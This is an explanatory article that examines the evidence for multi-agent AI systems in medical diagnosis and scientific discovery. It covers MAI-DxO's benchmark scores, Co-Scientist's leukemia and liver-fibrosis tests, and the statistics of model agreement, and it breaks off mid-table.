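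In one example from the developers' preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the roles, OpenAI's model o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. With the roles, o3 considered from the first round that the patient might have been poisoned in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for $795 in total.

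凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells a later case in which a patient had leg weakness, repeated falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and ended up attributing the illness to a combination of factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach bypass and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

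These cases show how the roles could help, but not how often they do or which roles matter. The preprint's five variants of MAI-DxO differ in budget, permitted actions and number of runs. None removes a role, such as Dr. Challenger, so the preprint doesn't measure how many diagnoses would change without it.

One model plays all five roles, so the main results are better evidence for giving one model a careful diagnostic procedure than for having several models work together. The exception is the "ensemble" variant, which runs several panels separately and has another panel choose among their diagnoses.

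### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 preprint, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, and its tests cost an average of $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO with o3 reached 79.9% at $2,397 per case. With one panel and no budget limit, MAI-DxO reached 81.9% at $4,735, and the MAI-DxO ensemble reached 85.5% at $7,184.

The 3.3-point gain from that single panel was not statistically significant, although the saving was. The ensemble's gain was significant, but the ensemble used several runs and was compared with a single run of o3. Weaker models gained more from the roles, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

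Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The main tests used GPT-5. The scores here come from a Russian news report, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), which gives them to one decimal place. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference works and the internet. On 325 cases of patients who came in through emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

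Without a budget limit, MAI-DxO ordered about $5,431 of tests per difficult case, more than the physicians' $4,725. Tighter limits cut this to $2,241 with 80.9% accuracy, or $1,303 with 79.6%.

### How much of the lead comes from orchestration

The headline comparison with physicians combines the effect of using a strong model with the effect of organizing its work. The score of the same model without MAI-DxO allows a rough split:

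$$83.2 - 36.1 = (78.9 - 36.1) + (83.2 - 78.9).$$

GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, so the model accounts for 42.8 points of the 47.1-point lead, or about nine tenths, and the orchestration for the other 4.3.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives results for other models, and those results split differently.

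| Cases | Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Lead due to model | Lead due to orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 43 points | 4 points |
| Difficult | GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | 36 points | about 15 points |
| Difficult | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | 10 points | about 22 points |
| Emergency | GPT-5 | about 80% | 80.3% | about 33 points | almost none |
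| Emergency | GPT-5.5 | about 85% | about 85% | about 38 points | almost none |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, most of the lead came from orchestration. But the orchestrated Gemini model still did worse than GPT-5 alone, so someone with access to both would have gained more by switching to GPT-5 than by adding roles to Gemini.

GPT-5's gain of 4.3 points corresponds to about 13 cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases changed in each direction. If orchestration corrected 13 cases and introduced no errors, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it corrected 43 and introduced errors in 30 others, the net gain would be the same, but chance could easily have produced it.

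Oddly, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 on the difficult cases when working alone, but better with MAI-DxO. Сизов describes the single model's instructions as a short, simple prompt. The prompt in the 2025 preprint was a few lines long and explained little beyond how to order tests, ask questions and submit a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 may have needed more guidance about when to keep investigating. If so, some of its 15-point gain came from correcting a weak prompt, and a single agent with better instructions could have achieved that part too. This is plausible because Starace found that the surrounding software alone can move a model's score by 28 points. Microsoft could test it by giving the single model one well-written diagnostic procedure, with no characters or debate.

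Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that accuracy gains shrink as models approach the maximum score. This may explain why GPT-5 gained less than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it doesn't explain the emergency cases well. Orchestration added almost nothing there, even though GPT-5.5 alone got about 15% of them wrong. Perhaps the roles mainly help with rare diseases that a model would not otherwise consider. The emergency cases it missed may also have lacked the information needed for a diagnosis, which debate could not have supplied.

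At least on the difficult cases, the savings are better evidence for orchestration than the accuracy. GPT-5 alone ordered about $8,400 of tests per case, while MAI-DxO with a strict budget got slightly more cases right for $1,303. In the emergency cases, the roles made little difference to cost either. The comparison is also biased toward MAI-DxO if the single model had the same kind of prompt as in 2025, because that prompt included an instruction to ask enough questions and request enough tests, but nothing about cost. A single agent given the prices might have spent much less.

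SDBench's costs are estimates of medical spending. A program matches each test to a billing code and looks up its price at one large US health system, and each visit adds $300. Running the model cost only about 15 cents per case in the 2025 study. If adding roles or extra runs avoids even one unnecessary scan, the extra computing cost hardly matters. Medicine is therefore one of the fields where a network could be worth using even if it needs many times the tokens of a single model.

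### Who the physicians were

For the 2025 preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. The researchers barred them from using search engines, partly because the original cases are online. The physicians were also supposed to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, less than most doctors would spend on a patient whose illness their colleagues couldn't diagnose.

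The physicians also worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI scores covered all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases, so this difference did not favor them. Microsoft's researchers had kept those 56 hidden while they designed MAI-DxO, and most were too recent to have been in the models' training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain the 2025 results. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, after the journal had published all the cases.

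The *Science* study removed the least realistic restriction by letting physicians use reference materials. Physicians without them scored 22.3% on the difficult cases, about 14 points lower than those with them. That difference is more than three times the gain from adding orchestration to GPT-5. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) accordingly described MAI-DxO as "more than twice as accurate" as physicians, down from the 2025 claim of four times as accurate.

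The physicians in the new study were again generalists, including hospital and emergency doctors, and each worked alone. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to a specialist or discuss them with a team, but no group of specialists has yet taken the test. The preprint raises the question of whether a model with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. A lone generalist is a reasonable comparison for a clinic with one doctor and no specialist nearby, but a poor one for "medical superintelligence", which Microsoft defines as outperforming the strongest health systems that humans run.

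### What a simulated patient leaves out

Every patient in the difficult set has a disease that someone eventually identified, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and 10 of them have a rare, serious disease. A system that finds 8 of the 10 but also suspects a serious disease in 5% of the others would raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one in seven of its warnings would be right. On a benchmark of just the 10 sick patients, the system would score 80% accuracy. The false alarms would lead to more scans and biopsies, some of them harmful.

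The gatekeeper also gives more reliable answers than a real patient would. It answers from a file that doctors put together after solving the case, and any result it invents has to agree with that file. Real patients contradict themselves, and real tests are sometimes wrong. In the hand sanitizer case, the patient's admission made the quick diagnosis possible, and a real patient might have denied it. Since questions in SDBench are almost free and the answers are reliable, the benchmark probably rewards asking questions more than a hospital would.

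The system also receives findings as text, so it doesn't examine patients or read scans itself. SDBench doesn't account for waiting, pain or the risks of a procedure. It ends at the diagnosis, so it doesn't test whether the treatment would have been safe or effective.

### Evidence from patients and their records

Records of real patients remove some of these problems. In a study in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a reasoning model from OpenAI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that their experiments included cases from the hospital's emergency department. The researchers scored diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival through hospital admission. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the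 model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

This single model, working without a panel, had a lead of 12 points. MAI-DxO's lead on Microsoft's emergency cases was 33 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, cases, scoring and tasks. The Boston model worked from medical profiles and patient histories, while MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask.

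*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a test that covers more of a doctor's work. It compares an AI agent called MIRA with ten physicians, including a radiologist and a blood and cancer specialist, on records from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess. The ground truth includes each patient's main diagnosis, the tests from the first 24 hours, the procedures and the medication. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's treatment decisions with the hospital's, but the hospital's decisions were not necessarily the best. The records also contain results only for tests that a doctor ordered. If an agent orders a different test, the researchers have to withhold the result or invent one, a problem Microsoft also had with its gatekeeper.

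In October 2026, Google published a clinical study of AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system, in *The Lancet*. In the study, conducted with Beth Israel Deaconess, AMIE spoke with patients during real urgent-care visits while physicians supervised in real time. A study like this can show whether a system is usable and safe under supervision, but it would need a comparison group of patients who used a single model to show that a network is better.

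Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients will receive their usual care, from triage to the decision on whether they can safely go home. Those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the doctors. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, expects it to be the largest study of its kind. Patients will describe their symptoms in their own words, and presumably many will turn out not to be seriously ill. The study could therefore provide the first estimate of how often MAI-DxO raises false alarms.

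In the design Сизов describes, MAI-DxO works alongside normal care and doesn't direct it, so the study can't show whether patients do better when doctors use it. When the system and the doctors disagree, the comparison alone won't show who was right. The researchers would have to follow patients for weeks or months to learn the correct diagnoses.

The description also doesn't mention any patients who would talk to the underlying model alone. Giving the recorded conversations to GPT-5 afterwards wouldn't fill this gap, because GPT-5 might have asked questions that the patients never answered. Researchers would have to randomly assign patients to MAI-DxO or to the same model with a good single-agent prompt. Orchestration added almost nothing in the simulated emergency cases, so such a trial would need many patients to detect a difference, if there is one.

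## What evidence is there of gains in science?

Microsoft could score MAI-DxO against diagnoses that doctors had already confirmed, but there are no confirmed answers for a new drug target or an unexplained biological mechanism. Software can check a mathematical proof, but testing a biological hypothesis usually requires an experiment, so researchers test only a few of the hypotheses a network produces. Most of the evidence of gains in science comes from a small number of laboratory successes, along with expert ratings and analyses of existing data.

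### How the systems divide the work

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that assigns tasks to six kinds of agents, all running on Gemini 2.0. A Generation agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses. A Reflection agent reviews them, first quickly and without web search, then with search for those that pass. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks winners, and a Proximity agent groups similar ideas. An Evolution agent writes improved versions of the best hypotheses, which then compete with the originals. A Meta-review agent summarizes recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

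Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as a chess player does. In the standard formula, hypothesis A should beat hypothesis B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The rating depends only on which hypotheses the Ranking agent prefers. It can therefore rise without the hypotheses becoming any more accurate.

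Stanford's Virtual Lab works like a series of meetings. A principal investigator agent sets the agenda, specialists such as an immunologist contribute, and a critic looks for errors. According to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, people gave high-level direction, did the laboratory work and wrote about 1% of the text. Slides from a Stanford lecture also show agents preparing for a project by choosing topics, writing their own search queries and summarizing the papers they find. The agents designed proteins with three existing programs: ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta. Some of the credit for the designs therefore belongs to these programs, which a single agent could also have used.

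The Virtual Biotech, also from Stanford, copies the structure of a drug company. A "Chief Scientific Officer" agent agrees on the question with the user and assigns analyses to specialist agents in areas such as genetics, chemistry and clinical data. According to *The Virtual Biotech*, another agent reviews the methods and claims, and can prompt further analysis if the evidence is incomplete.

The scientists who built or used these systems also did most of the testing.

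| System and task | Who tested the output, and how | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukemia drugs | Google's collaborators, on cells in the laboratory | Effects on non-leukemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Stanford collaborators, on miniature livers grown from stem cells | Two targets chosen by a scientist |
| Co-Scientist, bacterial gene transfer | Microbiologists who had already done the experiments | Their own unpublished finding |
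| Virtual Lab, proteins that bind the COVID-19 virus | Biohub, a research partner, in binding tests | The original proteins |
| Virtual Biotech, predictors of a drug's success | The agents, using records of past trials | Drugs with less specific targets |

### From 30 proposals to three working drugs

Co-Scientist's search for leukemia drugs shows how laboratory validation works. Google's researchers wanted to find existing drugs that might treat a different disease, because such drugs already have safety records. They gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. They focused the laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

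The researchers gave cancer specialists the 30 top-ranked proposals for this disease. The specialists chose five existing drugs, favoring those that affect several processes linked to relapse and resistance. Laboratory staff exposed four lines of leukemia cells, and one line of non-leukemia cells as a control, to a range of doses and measured how many cells survived. They repeated each experiment three times.

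Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin worked, but the other two drugs, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, did not. A drug's IC50 is the concentration that reduces the measured activity by half, so a lower value means a stronger effect. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the leukemia lines and much higher in the control cells.

In a second round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. This time Co-Scientist received no expert feedback and no data on which genes cancer cells depend on. Specialists again chose which drugs to test. They picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. One can measure this by dividing the IC50 in the control cells by the IC50 in each leukemia line.

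| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 | Control IC50 divided by this IC50 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 nM | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | 1 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 nM | 0.21 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 nM | 0.10 |

Gottweis and colleagues highlight the 18-fold difference for KG-1a. But KIRA6 was barely more potent against NOMO-1 than against the control, and it took about five to ten times as much to affect the other two leukemia lines. "One of three drugs worked" therefore means that one drug was selective against one of four types of leukemia cell. This is a much narrower result than the success count suggests, but it could still be useful, because KG-1a cells are unusually primitive and drugs that target such cells might help some patients.

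The researchers also tested seven combinations of drugs. For pairs, they used the combination index,

$$CI = \frac{d_1}{D_1} + \frac{d_2}{D_2},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the doses that together produce a given effect, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the doses that each drug would need to produce it alone. If two drugs need 10 and 20 units alone but only 2 and 6 together, the index is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. A value below 1 means that the drugs strengthen each other. The combinations mostly did so in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some interfered with each other.

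All of these are tests on cells in a dish. A drug that kills cells there may not reach the patient's bone marrow at a safe dose. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experiments as a viability check before proper preclinical work.

### What selection by people does to the success rate

Researchers tested five of Co-Scientist's 30 proposals, and three (60%) worked. The success rate for all 30 could be anywhere from 10%, if the 25 untested proposals would all have failed, to 93%, if they would all have worked.

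The specialists presumably chose drugs that they expected to work. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that would work, $a$ the chance that a specialist selects a proposal that would work, and $c$ the chance of selecting one that would fail. The expected success rate among the selected drugs is roughly

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)c}.$$

Suppose only six of the 30 proposals would have worked. If the specialists picked half of those six and one in 12 of the other 24, they would have picked three working drugs and two failures, which is the observed result. If they couldn't tell which proposals would work, the same result would suggest that about 18 of the 30 would have worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the list was good or the specialists chose well from a mediocre one. Five tests is also a very small sample. Even if the specialists had drawn the five at random, the 95% interval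 for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

For a hospital laboratory with its own specialists, the combined rate may be the one that matters. Google designed Co-Scientist to work with scientists, and the work took little of the specialists' time. An expert clinician wrote the leukemia prompt in less than an hour, and the final review took about three hours. But the combined rate is weak evidence of how well a system would perform if it chose its own experiments. To estimate the network's contribution, the laboratory could have tested a random sample of the 30, or asked the same specialists to pick five drugs from the original 2,300 without Co-Scientist's list.

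Researchers also select before anyone ranks a hypothesis, when they choose which problems to try and which results to publish. OpenScientist's developers presented it in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026 through five case studies. Case studies can show that a system can produce useful results, but estimating how often it does so would require counting its failures too.

### Laboratory tests with a comparison

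The study of liver fibrosis, scarring that can destroy the liver, included a small comparison with human choices. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might involve chemical changes that alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence. Experts chose three of the 15 top-ranked proposals, according to the newsletter article *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*. One of the study's researchers chose two other targets after reading the literature.

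Guan and colleagues tested drugs against all five targets in miniature livers grown from human stem cells. They had engineered the cells to glow when producing collagen, the main material of scars. They then added a drug and a protein that causes scarring, and measured the glow and the number of surviving cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked scarring without harming the cells, while drugs against the scientist's two targets did not reduce scarring. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

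A score of two out of three against zero out of two favors Co-Scientist, but only slightly. If exactly two of the five targets work, and the five were divided at random, both would fall in the group of three with probability

$$\binom{3}{2} \Big/ \binom{5}{2} = \frac{3}{10}.$$

The human side of the comparison was also one person, who may not have been at their best. The researchers told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that the published data came from a single prompt, which makes it less likely that they picked the best of many runs. A more important limitation for patients is that the researchers added the drugs at the same time as the scarring signal. The experiment therefore shows that the drugs can prevent scars from forming, but patients usually see a doctor after scars have formed.

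The Virtual Lab's test depended less on people's preferences. Its agents designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins derived from antibodies, by modifying existing ones to attach to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. The work appeared in *Nature* in July 2025, and Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* names John Pak of Biohub and James Zou of Stanford as the study's co-senior authors. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) reports that two of the nanobodies bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus.

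The success rate of two out of 92, about 2%, isn't comparable with Co-Scientist's 60%, because binding two versions of a changing virus is a different and possibly harder test than slowing the growth of cancer cells. Several other nanobodies also showed promising results. One of the two successful nanobodies was a modified version of Ty1, which served as a control. The original Ty1 didn't bind the JN.1 variant at all and the modified version did, so the change in binding must have come from the new design. The tests don't show that the nanobodies prevent infection, or that a team of agents was necessary to design them.

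### Findings from existing data

The best-known result in *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) came from analyzing 55,984 clinical trials, without laboratory work, to find out what successful drugs have in common. More than 37,000 agents extracted the trials' outcomes, and others linked each drug's target to genetic data. 凤凰网 reports that each agent handled a single trial and that the whole analysis took less than a week. The work was mostly reading in parallel, so an ordinary program could have done it by calling one model once per trial, as in the test of 80 unrelated clinical jobs.

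The agents found that drugs targeting genes active in only a few types of cell were 40% more likely to advance from the first phase of clinical trials to the second, and 48% more likely to reach the market. Their rate of adverse events was 32% lower. These figures are relative, so if 10% of other drugs reached the market, about 15% of these drugs would. The finding is plausible, because a drug whose target is absent from most of the body has fewer places to cause side effects.

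Occasional random mistakes in reading the trials would probably have weakened this pattern rather than created it. Suppose the true rates of progress were 70% and 50%, a ratio of 1.4. If agents recorded the wrong outcome in a random 10% of trials, the measured rates would be 66% and 50%, a ratio of 1.32. Systematic mistakes are more worrying because they could create a false pattern. This could happen if the agents misread trials of one kind of drug more often, and that kind also tended to have specific targets. Even if the agents read every trial correctly, the drugs may differ in other ways that affect their success. A company choosing a target would want to know whether the pattern predicts the outcomes of trials that were unfinished when the agents did their analysis.

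The same network also proposed attacking B7-H3, a protein found on some lung tumors, with an antibody that carries a toxic drug to the cancer cells. In a third application, it suggested why a trial of a treatment for ulcerative colitis had failed. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) describes the B7-H3 proposal as a "promising treatment for lung cancer", but Stanford's own page says that the system's analyses "generate hypotheses that require further testing and validation".

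OpenAI did even more work in parallel on a single disease. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reported in October 2026 that thousands of agents analyzed millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and found "possible clues" about neurodegenerative disease. The speed matters if analysis had been holding the research back. The clues still need to be tested in experiments, and findings in mice often don't carry over to people.

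Anthropic searched DNA databases and went one step further by testing a result in its own laboratory. According to 凤凰网, 950 agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to look for unfamiliar systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20. An agent noticed evenly spaced repeats near one of the enzymes. The repeats resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed that cells turn the repeats into short RNAs. Biologists had already seen related enzymes but not the larger system around this one. The laboratory work confirmed that part of the system is active but not that it is useful, because nobody yet knows what it does or whether it can cut or copy DNA.

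### Which statements in a report are accurate

Laboratory tests usually examine only a network's best ideas. An auditor can learn more about its ordinary reliability by sampling statements from its reports. *Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025) describes such an audit of a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. The system's data-analysis agents and literature-search agents share a structured record of their findings. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4% accurate.

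| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The difference between data analysis and literature claims is small enough to be due to chance. Interpretation looks less reliable, although with only 19 statements the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%. Experts may also disagree more about what findings mean than about whether a calculation is right, so some statements marked wrong could be defensible.

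The overall average is a poor guide to a report's conclusions, which depend on several statements at once. Suppose a conclusion needs two results of data analysis, one claim from the literature and one interpretation. If errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.855^2 \times 0.821 \times 0.579 \approx 0.35.$$

A reader who trusts 79% of individual statements should trust this conclusion much less, and should first check the interpretation, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

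People can repeat a data analysis without trusting the agent that did it. Robin, a network built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, searches the literature, proposes experiments and analyzes the results. According to Clinical Laboratory International, human analysts worked from the same raw data and confirmed the conclusions of Robin's analysis agent, Finch. Robin also combines several separate runs of an analysis into a consensus, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*. This should remove accidental mistakes that occur in one run, but not mistakes that occur in every run.

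A false claim about the literature is easier and quicker to catch when the cited paper doesn't exist than when the paper is real but doesn't support the claim. Invented references are becoming more common in research generally. Marshall cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026. Those papers came from people using AI in many ways, so the figures don't measure how often networks invent references.

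### Were the hypotheses already in the literature?

When Google first announced its liver fibrosis results, Steven O'Reilly of a British biotechnology company objected that "the drugs identified are all well established to be antifibrotic", according to Futurism. Pathologist Favia Dubyk said the leukemia results were too vague for scientists to take seriously. Google's researchers have since answered that complaint by publishing dose curves and naming the cell lines. O'Reilly's objection is harder to answer, because a new experiment can't make an already known idea new. The liver study's stronger contribution may be showing how the drugs act in human tissue.

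The drug proposals in the leukemia study also differ in novelty. Doctors had already tried binimetinib, the most potent drug of the first round, in a small trial on patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment, and it helped few of them. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as a first treatment for patients who had not yet received chemotherapy. The KIRA6 proposal was more novel, since researchers had studied the drug's target in this leukemia but not the drug itself. Co-Scientist rated the idea as moderately novel, which seems fair.

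A network can rate novelty sensibly only if it can search for earlier work. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's Reflection agent ideas that scientists had already published. It gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. But Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can mistake an old idea for a new one if the earlier work is behind a paywall. It can also miss that an idea has been tried and failed, because scientists often don't publish failed experiments.

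Unpublished results offer a better test, since a network can't look them up. José Penadés and colleagues had spent years investigating how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first matched the team's unpublished finding that the pieces of DNA attach to tails from different viruses, which let them enter new hosts. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and it did not.

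Co-Scientist therefore could not have copied the whole answer, but an important part of it had already been published. A 2023 paper from Penadés's group showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses to spread. The remaining step was to realize that they can use tails from viruses that infect other species. Co-Scientist deserves credit for ranking that possibility first, though Penadés had given it a well-chosen question that he knew had an answer, and finding such questions is a large part of research.

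FutureHouse replies to the same objection that a useful idea may look obvious afterwards. Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, which doctors already use for other eye conditions. It suggested that the drug would help cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and laboratory tests supported this. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that, as far as the developers know, nobody had proposed this class of drug for the disease. The developers accept that it wasn't the kind of bold leap that only an AI would make. FutureHouse (2025) makes a stronger claim of novelty for a second drug, KL001, which Robin suggested could produce a similar effect by changing the cells' daily rhythm. Nature Asia notes that Robin's potential treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

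In drug development, a lack of novelty can be reassuring. The Stanford Daily reports that Merck reached the same B7-H3 design as the Virtual Biotech. A large company's investment suggests the idea is sensible, but it also means patients might have received such a drug without the network. Zhang and colleagues seem aware of this, because they say the agents also looked for "differentiation opportunities", or ways to distinguish a new drug from competing ones.

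### Would one model have done as well?

Even when several agents together produce a new and correct hypothesis, a single model might have found it too. The leukemia study didn't test any drugs proposed by a single model. In the closest comparison in the same paper, experts ranked answers from Co-Scientist and three single models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had written each answer. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

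However, the average rank across four systems is always 2.5. If the experts had ranked the answers at random, a system's average over 11 goals would typically differ from 2.5 by about 0.34, more than twice Co-Scientist's lead of 0.14 over that average. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest scores for novelty and impact, at 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

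Co-Scientist did much better when models were the judges. On 15 difficult goals, its Elo rating eventually rose well above those of single models and of the experts' own best guesses. Four outside judge models also preferred its answers. But the Elo ratings came from Co-Scientist's own Ranking agent, and all the judges might reward detail or polish that doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true. The systems also used unequal resources, and newer single models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive with much less compute.

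Gottweis and colleagues removed or changed individual parts of the network. Some of these tests used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. One measure was AUC, the probability that a reviewer scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Part of the network | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool for the Reflection agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
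| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on the researchers' own dataset | 0.521 | 0.597 |

Most of the improvements are small, and even the reviewer with the best AUC often ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. These tests are evidence that searching, revising and learning from earlier criticism help. One model could do all three in a single loop, so the tests don't show that the work had to be divided among agents.

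According to The Stanford Daily, the Virtual Lab's developers argue that several perspectives improve research. A few experiments have tested a related idea by changing how research agents share their work. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had agents write papers on improving a small model's accuracy at mathematics. When the agents could read their own earlier papers, their best method raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%, a relative gain of 11.4%. They made less progress without those papers. When several groups also shared papers with one another, the relative gain was 13.7%. The groups progressed faster together but used more compute, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference. The best single-group method improved results on other benchmarks by only 3.3% on average, which suggests that some of the original gain was specific to the 500 questions the agents had been trying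 to improve on.

Experiments with larger populations of agents have so far been inconclusive. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) gave about ten thousand agents a shared budget and had the lead agents compete for grants. One group of agents reported that it could train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less compute by growing it from a smaller trained model. Other groups tested the underlying claim and disagreed about whether it held. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their arrangement with a central planner or an unorganized population at equal compute. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. That is evidence that organizing agents can help, but not that 16 organized agents outperform one agent with the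 whole budget.

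## When does agreement among models show that an answer is right?

Laboratories can test only a few of a network's hypotheses, and most users of AI don't have a laboratory. An easier check is to ask several models the same question and trust the answer more if they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned the same mistakes in training or influenced one another's answers.

### The arithmetic of seven votes

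In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a majority can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability $p$ and that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. If $p$ is above 50%, a majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If $p$ is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

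Suppose seven voters are each right 70% of the time. The probability that exactly $k$ of them are right is

$$\binom{7}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{7-k}.$$

The majority is right if $k$ is 4, 5, 6 or 7, which has a total probability of

$$0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874.$$

All seven are right 8.24% of the time ($0.7^7$) and all wrong only 0.02% of the time ($0.3^7$). A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability

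$$\frac{0.7^7}{0.7^7 + 0.3^7} = 0.997.$$

Now suppose that half the time the seven share one draw. On those occasions they all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they vote independently as before. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.874 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.787.$$

All seven are right with probability $0.5 \times 0.0824 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.391$, and all wrong with probability $0.5 \times 0.0002 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.150$. A unanimous answer is right with probability

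$$\frac{0.391}{0.391 + 0.150} = 0.72.$$

Each voter is as accurate as before, but a unanimous answer is now hardly any more reliable than one voter's answer. Even with a million voters, the majority would be right only 85% of the time, because on half the questions they would still all give the same answer, right or wrong.

| Vote | Chance the majority is right, independent voters | Chance the majority is right, shared draw half the time |
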